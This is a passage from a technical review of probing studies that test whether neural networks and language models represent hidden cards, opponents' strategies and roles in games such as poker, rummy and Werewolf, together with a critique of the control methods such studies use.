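Kamel and colleagues attribute the later decline to compression, in which deeper layers keep what is useful for predicting tokens and lose "input variables such as hand equity". This explanation is plausible for a quantity that follows from visible cards. It is harder to reconcile with their argument that good prediction requires a belief, because deeper layers should then keep that belief.

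They also plotted activations from about 200,000 test samples in two dimensions. With t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together, the points clustered by hand rank. Pairs formed several clusters, which the researchers think correspond to different kinds of pair, such as jacks and kings. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects vectors onto the directions in which they vary most, produced triangles. The researchers compare these with the belief geometry of Shai and colleagues and suggest that the corners may be confident beliefs about a hand rank and the interior may be mixtures. They leave testing this to future work.

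The resemblance is weak evidence. Shai and colleagues' theory predicted the shape from the process that generated their data, but Kamel and colleagues had no predicted shape to compare with theirs. Any three clusters form a triangle unless they lie on a line. And if a player's cards are visible, their current hand rank is certain, so a belief that mixed several ranks would be wrong.

### Language models and an opponent's card

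Sobotka and colleagues chose targets that really are hidden. They studied Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Qwen3 32B from Alibaba and gpt-oss 20B from OpenAI, which all have public weights and had no special training for these games.

The simplest games were repeated matrix games, in which two players simultaneously choose A or B and a table gives the payoffs. The researchers simulated up to 30 rounds between two fixed random strategies, put the history in a prompt and asked the model for its next action. The hidden quantity was the opponent's strategy. In a variant with no history, the target was the game's Nash equilibrium, which a player can calculate from the payoffs.

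In the three-player Kuhn poker game, language models played against each other with cards numbered 1 to 20. Each started with 100 chips and could bet seven different amounts, from 1 to 50. In The Chameleon, a party game, three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide that it doesn't know the word. Each player gives a one-word clue. The probes' targets were the secret word and the chameleon's identity.

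All the probes were linear, and they read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. For poker, the researchers collected 2,000 hands and used 1,300 to train the probe, 300 to choose settings such as the layer, and 400 to test it. The best layer was 20 of 80 in Llama and 60 of 64 in Qwen3.

Sobotka and colleagues compared each probe with two baselines, a random guess and the most common answer in the probe's training data. They also asked the model the same question in words, which they call a verbal probe. In poker, they added a question asking which card the opponent most likely had and compared the probabilities the model gave to the numbers 1 to 20.

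| Hidden quantity | Test trials | Chance of a correct guess | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy in a matrix game | 800 | does not apply | probe |
| Nash equilibrium of a matrix game | 800 | does not apply | probe |
| Opponent's card in Kuhn poker | 400 | 1 in 19 | probe |
| Secret word in The Chameleon | 230 | 1 in 16 | stated answer |
| Identity of the chameleon | 230 | 1 in 3 | probe |

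The chance values in the table assume a player who can rule out their own card or role. The score in the first two rows is total variation distance because the target is a distribution. The fourth row is an exception because the researchers had no trained probe for the secret word. They instead measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's own vectors for the 16 candidate words.

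### How much the poker score shows

The probes beat both baselines in every game, but the paper shows the poker accuracies only as bars in a chart and gives no figures in the text. With 20 cards, both baselines should score around 5 per cent. On 400 hands, a probe with 10 per cent accuracy would beat them by a statistically significant margin, so significance alone doesn't show whether a probe has found a faint trace of the card or a good estimate of it.

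The chart also doesn't show the highest accuracy possible, which depends on how closely the models' betting follows their cards. If they bet the same way with every card, even a perfect reasoner could guess the card correctly only 1 time in 19. Accuracy is also a harsh measure because, when the card is 14, a guess of 15 counts as just as wrong as a guess of 2.

The training set was also small. A linear map from Llama's 8,192-entry activation vectors to 20 cards has over 160,000 weights, and the probe had to learn them from 1,300 hands. Such a probe may well miss information that is present, so its score is better read as a lower limit on what the activations contain.

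A probe could also beat the baselines by combining stored bets with the rule that big bets mean high cards. The matrix games provide direct evidence that activations store past actions. After about 20 passes through its training data, a probe could recover the opponent's first and most recent actions almost perfectly from Llama's activations at the end of 15 rounds. Probes needed more training to recover actions from the middle rounds. In a PCA of the activations, the opponent's first action aligned with higher-variance directions than the opponent's type did.

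An opponent's fixed strategy is easy to estimate from stored actions because it is close to the share of rounds in which the opponent chose A. Sobotka and colleagues ran a surface baseline to rule out this kind of explanation, but only with Llama on the matrix games, not for the poker result.

### Probed and stated beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues interpret the difference between probe estimates and models' stated answers as a gap between what models represent and what they report. In some cases, the stated answers were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. If a model's activations contain a better estimate than the one it gives when asked, its answers understate what it has inferred.

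But the comparison favors the probe, which learned from 1,300 hands with the opponent's card revealed and could pick up how these particular players bet. The model had to answer without seeing any such hands. If the players bet large amounts mainly with middling cards, for example, a trained probe would learn this, while the model would have to guess it. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the probe learned about the players' policies, on which the posterior depends. Fitting a simple correction to the model's stated probabilities, using the same 1,300 hands, would show how much.

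This objection has less force for the Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium follows from the payoffs in the prompt, so the probe had no facts about particular opponents to learn. It could still learn from labelled examples how to map the activations to an equilibrium, but a surface baseline of the same linear form failed to produce the equilibrium.

The models also gave their stated answers without any written reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and found strong improvements in almost all scenarios. No one outside the companies can probe these models' activations, so we don't know whether a gap remains between what a probe would decode and what the models answer.

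In the matrix games, the pattern was similar for the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and for versions without instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Beliefs were easier to decode from the 14-billion-parameter model than from the smaller one for some targets, but harder for others.

### More reasoning steps, lower scores

In another set of matrix games, the researchers told the model in the prompt that its opponent was one of two types, and they used the probe to identify which. They varied the number of "reasoning hops", the steps needed to infer the type from the history.

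With one hop, the prompt gave each type's strategy. In the printed example, the first type plays A 28 per cent of the time and the second 63 per cent. With two hops, each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds. With three hops, the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type, so the model had to work out the equilibrium strategies before comparing them with the history.

Probes of the larger models were right more than 75 per cent of the time with one hop and less than 65 per cent with two. With three hops, accuracy fell further or levelled off, in some cases close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models can represent each ingredient separately but struggle to combine them. A nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the decline doesn't seem to result from using only linear probes.

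Part of the decline may come from the tasks themselves, because even a perfect reasoner can't always tell two random strategies apart. Assuming both types are equally likely, we estimate from the paper's one-hop example that an ideal reasoner who has seen eight rounds would be right about 85 per cent of the time, which is quite close to a score of 75 per cent.

The two-hop example is easier for an ideal reasoner. In red rounds, the first type plays A 82 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent, so a single red round identifies the type almost 90 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered better with two hops than with one. The smaller models had the information they needed but failed to combine it.

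The three-hop example is harder. Solving the two payoff tables shows that, in equilibrium, the types play A about 51 and 70 per cent of the time, so after eight rounds even an ideal reasoner would be right only about 72 per cent of the time. If this example is typical, low three-hop scores partly reflect a lower limit on achievable accuracy. That is uncertain with only one example per condition, but the possibility makes the drop from one hop to two better evidence of a failure to combine information.

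In Llama, the decodability of the opponent's type (with one hop) jumped at around layer 30, and predictions of the model's own next action improved between layers 35 and 40. The researchers take this as correlational evidence that the model infers the type before it selects an action. A sudden rise partway through the network suggests computation more strongly than an early peak that then fades, which is the pattern Kamel and colleagues found for equity.

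### Rummy and Skyjo

Two other studies from 2026 probed card-playing networks for hidden cards. Both networks learned mainly by playing, and neither is a language model.

Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a small network to play two-player Indian rummy, in which each player tries to arrange 13 cards into runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of a face-up pile or an unseen card from the deck, then discards one card face up. The network first learned to imitate a search-based program's moves in 10,000 games against itself, then improved by playing against simpler programs. Mohan recorded the network's 256 activations at every decision in 6,000 games and trained a linear probe to predict from them which of the 52 cards the opponent held. Positions from the same game never appeared in both the training and the test data.

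The baseline was a card counter that gives equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere. The probe's 13 top-ranked cards include 47.2 per cent of the opponent's hand, while the card counter's include 37.3 per cent. The probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a card the opponent holds above one they don't, was 0.744, and the card counter's was 0.710. Mohan concludes that the probe identifies cards "beyond what public information alone can determine".

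But the card counter doesn't use all the public information. When an opponent takes the 7♥ from the face-up pile and keeps it, everyone knows where the 7♥ is, but the card counter treats it like any unseen card. The network receives the opponent's pickups as a separate part of its input, so a probe could beat the card counter by copying that part. By a rough calculation, copying would explain the whole improvement in cards found if the opponent held about three such cards on average.

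A better test would leave these known cards out of the score. Pickups and discards still give evidence about the remaining cards, because a player who takes the 7♥ probably has cards that go with it, and one who discards it probably doesn't. A simple baseline model trained on the same pickups and discards would show whether the network had learned more about those cards than a simple model can.

*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) studied Skyjo, a card game in which each player has a grid of 12 cards, mostly face down at first, and tries to finish with a low total. It compared a standard game-playing network with one that also learned to predict the winner and the players' final ranks. Linear probes estimated the sum of the face-down cards from each network's activations, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games.

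For the standard network, R squared was not positive for either player's hidden cards, so the probe did no better than always guessing the average. For the modified network, R squared was 0.076 for the player's own hidden cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. Haile calls these values modest but sees them as traces of hidden information.

Skyjo is poorly suited to studying beliefs about opponents, because nobody has seen the face-down cards, including their owner, so an opponent's choices reveal nothing about them. Their total value can be predicted mostly by counting them. The average card in the deck is worth about 5, so ten face-down cards should add up to about 50 and two to about 10. If the number of face-down cards were spread evenly from zero to ten, that number alone would give an R squared of about 0.7. The probes' scores of 0.076 and 0.168 are much lower, even though the number of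 face-down cards was easy to decode from the same activations. The probes may have failed to generalise from one group of games to another, which would also explain why some scores were negative.

### Hidden roles and stated beliefs

In Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, some players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them from their statements and votes. A probe for another player's role would closely resemble a probe for an opponent's card. But apart from the Chameleon experiments, recent work on these games mostly measures what models say or do.

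*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying teams in Avalon from about 0.55 to 0.78. This shows that a model can learn to use the public evidence, but the score comes from its answers. *MafiaScope* (2026) uses the word "probe" for questions that software puts to a player without adding them to the player's record of the game. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) also has models write down what they think other players believe in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

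Another approach gives the player an explicit belief. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), a separate module ranks the suspects in Werewolf, and its top suspect was a werewolf 68.6 per cent of the time. That figure includes decisions by werewolves, who already know their teammates. When only the villagers' side had the module, the figure was 49.3 per cent.

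*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes on Werewolf games to detect deception. Each speaker's role is in its prompt, so a probe that recovers the role has found something the model has read. A similar problem would affect a probe of the Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the types of each other's pieces. The program's input includes, for every square, the probability of each of 12 enemy piece types, calculated as if the opponent had placed and moved pieces at random. To count as evidence that the network had inferred anything from the opponent's choices, a probe would have to predict the pieces better than these probabilities do.

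## Controls on the probe and on what the input already gives away

Most of the doubts about the poker scores come from missing comparisons. A probe can easily beat a random guess by memorising hands or adding up bets, so its score needs to be compared with a stronger baseline. Researchers who probed language models for grammar faced this problem earlier, and many of the standard controls come from their work between 2019 and 2022. Each control changes only one part of the experiment.

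| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| labels: a random one for each type of input | network, probe, inputs | the probe memorises |
| labels: shuffled among hands | network, probe, inputs | the score is luck, or reflects a feature that the shuffle preserves |
| which hands go into the training and test sets | network, type of probe, labels | the probe recognises combinations it has seen |
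| probe's input: the record instead of the activations | type of probe, labels, split | the probe does the inference from stored tokens |
| network's weights: random instead of trained | architecture, type of probe, hands | any network of this shape would do |

### A random equity for every starting hand

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, which gives every type of input a fixed random label. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. No network could have learned these tags from English text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The paper defines selectivity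 as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform almost equally well on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one can also memorise nearly any set of labels. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced this memorisation, but dropout, which randomly blanks entries during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help.

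The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest the reason is that a word's identity is easier to read in the first layer. Cards could likewise be easier to read in the early layers of Kamel and colleagues' poker network, where equity and hand rank were easiest to decode.

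A control task for poker would assign each of the 1,326 starting hands a random "equity" and reuse that value every time the hand is dealt. Before any public cards appear, a hand's real equity against random opponents is also a fixed number, so a probe with enough capacity could memorize either set of values.

Even a linear probe can memorise random numbers, but how well it does so depends on how the activations represent the hands. If they only list the two cards, the probe can only add a score for each card, and 52 scores capture about 4 per cent of the variation in 1,326 random numbers, one for each starting hand. If the network instead gives every starting hand its own unrelated vector of 768 entries, a linear probe can capture about 58 per cent. That is a correlation of 0.76, higher than the 0.59 that Kamel and colleagues reported for real equity. Actual activations are unlikely to make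 memorising this easy, but only a control task on the actual network would show how easy they make it.

Selectivity works less well when the target is uncertain. The record of play doesn't determine a hidden card, whereas a word in a sentence nearly always has one correct tag. In the Kuhn game with the one-in-three bluff, a probe that recovers the exact posterior predicts the right card in 83 per cent of hands. A control task with one fixed label for each of the six combinations of card and action has no uncertainty, so a strong probe could score 100 per cent. Selectivity would then be minus 17 points, even though the probe recovers the posterior exactly.

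A fairer control would give each combination the posterior of another combination and draw its labels from that. Experiments on simpler random processes have used a related control that shuffles the belief states.

### Shuffling the cards

Shuffling the labels among all the examples breaks any link between activations and target, and shows what a probe scores by luck. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes small language models that learned which of ten shapes went with each noun. A probe recovered the shape 99.2 per cent of the time, against an average of 11.5 per cent over 100 shuffles. Yet the models stayed at chance when they had to apply the pattern to new nouns. The probe had found stored pairs and no general rule. A probe for equity might likewise find a stored table of familiar hands.

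A full shuffle is a weak control for a probe that already has a separate test set, because chance patterns in the training hands don't carry over to new ones. A partial shuffle is more useful. Suppose researchers shuffle the first player's cards in the Kuhn game only among hands with the same action. The action still helps predict the first player's card, but the second player's card no longer does. A probe that reads only the action still scores 67 per cent, while one that also uses the second player's card drops from 83 to 67 per cent.

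### Holding out whole combinations

A random split can put nearly the same hand in both the training and test sets. In Kamel and colleagues' simulated games, player one received each starting hand about 1,500 times. A test hand may therefore be new as a whole even though the probe was trained on many hands with the same two private cards.

The remedy is to keep related examples together, either all in the training set or all in the test set. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how image-reading models judge hazards on construction sites, kept both images in each of its 355 pairs together, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scene from training. In hold'em, the four suited ace-king hands would have to stay together, since they have the same equity before the public cards appear.

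In the three-card game, holding out a combination can distinguish a posterior the network computes from tokens it only stores. Suppose the network has trained on every kind of hand, but the probe's training set leaves out all hands in which the second player holds a queen and faces a bet. In those hands, the correct posterior is 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king. No other combination reveals that ratio, because in every other hand with a bet the second player holds the jack or the king, and the opponent therefore cannot hold that card.

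A purely linear probe, fitted by least squares to the probabilities, gets the held-out case exactly right if the activations contain only the posterior, because it can learn from the other five combinations how each card's probability is encoded. If the activations contain only the tokens, the probe has to extrapolate from separate scores for the card and the action. It then outputs 1.21 for the jack, −0.86 for the queen and 0.64 for the king, which aren't valid probabilities, and the highest value is for the wrong card. Real activations would probably contain the tokens as well as any posterior, so the result would be less clean, but a correct answer would be hard to explain by stored tokens alone.

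Grouping the data still leaves some cues. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect corrupted values in problems given to a language model. It controlled for the identity of the problem, but noted that digits, units, magnitude and length could still give the corruption away, so it also tested the probes on types of error they had not been trained on. In poker, bet size and the length of the betting record could be similar cues.

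### The objection from information theory

All these controls try to stop the probe from doing the work itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this aim is confused. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the target. Activations can't hold more information than the input, and they hold no less if different inputs always produce different activations, since one could then recover the input. In that case

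I(target; activations) = I(target; input)

whatever the network has learned. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer, and researchers should use the strongest probe they can train, because its loss gives the tightest estimate.

Pimentel and colleagues replaced the control task with a control function, which throws away part of the activations' information. The gain is the extra uncertainty that results:

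gain = H(target | what remains) − H(target | activations)

where H is the average uncertainty in bits. They compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which has one vector per word. BERT held more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, which describe how words relate grammatically, it held at most 12 per cent more. Some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory and reflects the difficulty of training probes on limited data.

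In the Kuhn game, someone who knows only the second player's card has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first player's card. Someone who knows only the action has 0.90 bits, and someone who knows both has 0.45 bits. Knowing both therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.55 bits compared with knowing only the card, and by 0.45 bits compared with knowing only the action. A perfect probe will show these gains on any network that keeps both tokens, so it measures the game and the players' policies. Pimentel and colleagues concluded the same about grammar, writing that a perfect probe gives "insights about language and not about the actual representations".

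Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. Like Solinas and colleagues, they separate the probe's error from the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so a low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also derived that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same error if the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments support this less strongly than they suggest, because the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave similarly low correlations.

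In poker, a strong enough probe reaches the same loss from stored tokens as from a posterior the model has already computed, so the loss doesn't show whether the model or the probe did the inference. The probe has more computation left to do when it starts from the tokens. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and accept it as a meaningful question, but they didn't propose a measure of it.

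They also asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that people learn words by memory. Poker players also memorise the strength of starting hands, and a network that had stored such a table would have learned something real. A control task measures how well the probe can memorise, so its result isn't evidence against that network. The control is needed because a probe could build the table from its own training labels.

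### Linear or nonlinear

Hewitt and Liang's results support using linear probes, while the information-theoretic argument supports using the strongest probe available. Sobotka and colleagues also argue for linear probes, because every part of a transformer that reads the residual stream starts by applying a linear map to it, apart from a normalisation step. The network's next operation could therefore read whatever a linear probe can.

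This is a good argument that the network can use linearly readable information, but it doesn't show that the network computed that information, since a linear probe can obtain a posterior by adding up evidence from stored actions. The network may also be able to use information that a linear probe fails to find, because many parts of the network apply a nonlinear step after the linear map.

A nonlinear probe is still useful for checking failures. Sobotka and colleagues used one and found that extra reasoning hops lowered its accuracy too.

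When a probe succeeds, whether it is linear or nonlinear matters less than whether it was compared with an equally powerful predictor trained on the raw game record. A nonlinear probe that beats such a predictor is better evidence of learned beliefs about hidden cards than a linear probe that was never compared with one.

### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that includes how hard it is to learn the labels from the activations. It imagines a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and can do so with an online code.

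1. Alice and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its initial random weights and its training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels at a flat rate of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. They end up with identical probes, so Alice never has to send the weights.
4. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
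5. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels.

A probe that needs most of the data before it becomes accurate will use many bits to encode the early blocks. Compression is the number of bits needed to send all the labels at a flat rate divided by the number actually used, so 1 means no saving. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results.

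The measure correctly ranked real tags above random ones in a case where accuracy did the opposite. On ELMo's word embeddings, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. On the next layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones took 96.

In the Kuhn game the flat rate is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per card, and the exact posterior lowers this to 0.45 bits, so compression can't exceed a factor of 3.5. A probe that reads a finished posterior should approach that limit after fewer hands than one that has to learn scores for stored tokens. The difference would be slight in the Kuhn game, where three cards leave few scores to learn, but it could be large in hold'em, where the meaning of a bet depends on the board.

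Sobotka and colleagues applied the online code to the opponent's type in 500 one-hop matrix games. Compression peaked at 1.85 in Llama 3.1 70B, 1.82 in Qwen3 32B and 1.20 in gpt-oss 20B. It was about 1 in the early layers of all three models.

These figures should also be compared with the highest compression possible. With two equally likely types, the flat rate is one bit per label, so a compression of 1.85 means about 0.54 bits per label. In the printed one-hop example, an ideal reasoner who has seen eight rounds still has about 0.49 bits of uncertainty, which would limit compression to about 2. The limit varies with the strategies and the number of rounds, but the two larger models may be fairly close to it.

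Sobotka and colleagues take the compression as evidence that the probes aren't "fitting the target themselves". Compression above 1 shows only that the labels take fewer bits to send with the activations than at the flat rate, and this could also happen if the activations just stored the actions. A more relevant comparison is with the number of bits needed when Bob has the raw history instead of the activations. They don't report that number, but they did compare accuracies.

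### The surface baseline in the matrix games

The surface baseline was a linear model given the prompt's facts as numbers: the actions and payoffs of every earlier round, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the description of the two candidate types. It used the same training, validation and test games as the probe.

| Target | Surface baseline compared with the probe |
|---|---|
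| opponent's strategy | nearly as good |
| Nash equilibrium | at chance, while the probe was well above it |
| opponent's type | at chance, while the probe was well above it |

The first row makes the probe's success with the opponent's strategy weak evidence of inference in the model. The probe kept a small lead, but perhaps only because the strategy is close to a proportion of rounds, and calculating a proportion takes division, which a linear model can't do.

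The other rows are better evidence. Many plays of A suggest the first type if that type plays A more often, and the second type otherwise. If the order of the types is random, any fixed weight on the number of As is wrong as often as it is right, so a linear model of the input will fail. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already compared the history with the descriptions, at least in part. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the network itself computes the hidden quantity from the observations.

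They tested only Llama on matrix games, so there is no such baseline for the poker card, and the table's encouraging results may not carry over to it. The poker players followed fixed policies, so much of the evidence about a card can be added up action by action. This makes the card more like the opponent's strategy, where the baseline nearly matched the probe, than the opponent's type. A suitable baseline would take the player's own card and each action in order. It would be easy to train because it needs only the records of the 2,000 hands that Sobotka and colleagues already have.

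### Networks with random weights

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) used the smallest GPT-2, whose architecture Kamel and colleagues later adopted for poker. The paper's results for part-of-speech tagging, in per cent, were as follows.

| Probe and labels | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 |
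|---|---|---|
| linear, real tags | 89.6 | 38.8 |
| linear, random tags | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| nonlinear, real tags | 94.0 | 47.9 |
| nonlinear, random tags | 69.6 | 45.7 |

Always guessing the most common tag would be right 12.6 per cent of the time, so probes extract a good deal even from an untrained network. They seem to do this almost entirely by memorising words, since they do almost as well on random tags. The table also shows a flaw in control tasks. Accuracy on random tags fell when the network's weights were random, so it depends on the activations as well as on how much the probe can memorise.

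The result depends heavily on which parts of the network are random. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Their probe tagged words with 95.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 per cent for the fully trained network. The code length still rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

A probe on an untrained network would probably do better with poker than with English. A poker record uses a small vocabulary of cards and actions, so the probe sees every token many times and can learn what its random vector means. For equity against random hands, where everything relevant is visible, a probe on an untrained network might score nearly as well as one on the trained network. Kamel and colleagues could run this control on their existing hands without training another transformer.

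Probing an untrained network would also help with the matrix games. An untrained network also combines its inputs nonlinearly, though haphazardly, and a linear probe on thousands of these combinations can fit functions that a linear model of the raw facts can't. The surface baseline's failure therefore shows that the trained network combines the facts, but not that it learned to combine them usefully. Sobotka and colleagues don't report probes on an untrained network.

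Even a large advantage for the trained network would not rule out one of the rival explanations, which is that training taught the network only to carry the relevant cards and bets to the token that the probe reads.

### Random directions in 2026

Recent work has also applied random baselines to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction has a recognisable meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the directions or their patterns of activity to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the network's behaviour.

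*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that these controls don't remove all learning, because training still adjusts other parts of the autoencoder. It also describes a score that was higher for a random transformer than for a trained one, but that score was relative to each network's own probe accuracy, which was much lower for the random transformer. Poker researchers who compare trained and untrained networks should therefore report absolute scores.

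In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a random dictionary detected the effects of fine-tuning as clearly as a trained one. The detection remained valid, but it was no longer evidence about the trained dictionary's features. The control used only one random dictionary. Anyone who finds a "bluff" direction in a poker network with a sparse autoencoder would need to run the same check.

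### Accurate probes that never saw the concept

Random baselines don't reveal when a probe has learned a real feature other than the intended one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe for the sentiment of film reviews to the features it relies on. The most informative feature responded almost identically to positive and negative reviews, which suggests that it detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment. A poker probe might similarly rely on a feature that marks the last betting round.

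In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies on the wrong feature. They tested probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, using 148 concepts such as "car" and "horse".

1. They trained a linear probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. They ran it on further images without the concept and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. For "car", these might be empty roads.
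3. They trained a second probe to tell the wrongly flagged images from ordinary images without the concept. It never saw an example of the concept.
4. They tested both probes on new images with and without the concept.

The first probe was right 81 per cent of the time on average and the second 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The two probes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical). Probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy can evidently come from a concept's usual surroundings.

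Applying the same procedure to an opponent's card would be misleading. Suppose the second player holds the queen, and a probe predicts that the first player holds the king whenever the first player bets. Its false alarms are the hands where the first player bluffed with a jack. A second probe, trained to tell those hands from ones where the first player checked with a jack, would learn to detect a bet. It would then identify kings exactly as well as the first probe, because the bet is the only evidence about the card. The two probes would match even if the first had read a perfect posterior.

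The procedure suits visible targets such as hand rank. For a hidden card, researchers could label each hand by whether the posterior probability of a king exceeds one half, instead of by the card itself. A false alarm would then be a real mistake, such as a high estimate after a bet from a player who often bluffed in earlier hands. These labels require the exact posterior for every hand, which researchers can compute only if they know how the players choose their actions.

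## Comparison with exact posteriors

Researchers who build the random process behind the training data know how every token depends on the hidden state, so they can compute the exact posterior at each token. They can then work out what the activations should look like if the network represents that posterior, and check whether the actual activations match. Most work of this kind uses processes far simpler than poker.

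### A process with a known posterior

Shai and colleagues generated their data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. An observer who knows these matrices and has the belief η, written as a row of probabilities, updates it after seeing x:

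η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries and the new probabilities add up to 1. A dealt card never changes, so for a card the matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and the formula reduces to ordinary Bayes' rule.

Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The formula gives these beliefs:

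| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The order matters because the hidden state may have changed since the earlier token.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three possible tokens maps the triangle into a smaller region nearer a different corner, so the number of possible beliefs triples with every token. After ten tokens there are 59,049 possible beliefs, and they form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

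Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on next-token prediction alone. It had four layers, a residual stream of 64 entries and a context of ten tokens. They recorded the final layer's activations for every possible input and used least squares to fit a linear map from these activations to the exact beliefs. The plotted outputs of this map showed the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by about 0.02 or less.

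They ran three controls. In the first, they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and the error stayed about the same. Memorisation was unlikely anyway, because the map has only 195 adjustable numbers and there are 88,572 distinct contexts of up to ten tokens. In the second, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its link to the activations. The map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the regression cannot produce a fractal from just any set of vectors. In the third, they repeated the analysis at checkpoints during training. The fractal emerged gradually and its error fell along with the network's prediction loss, which rules out the architecture alone as the source of the pattern.

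Even with these controls, the probe could be finding only the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is an A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same holds for the other letters and their states. The next-token probabilities are therefore a rescaled copy of the belief, and a network that predicts well must have them, or their logarithms, at its last layer. The fractal shows that the network computes an accurate posterior, but not that it keeps any information beyond what it needs to predict the next token.

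### Beliefs that the next token doesn't need

The Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process separates the two. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer doesn't know at first where in this cycle the process is. The process has five hidden states, and the observer can reach 36 different beliefs.

Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token. Someone who knows that a new cycle is about to start expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and so does someone who knows that the first bit was 0 and the second comes next. Their predictions differ only for later tokens.

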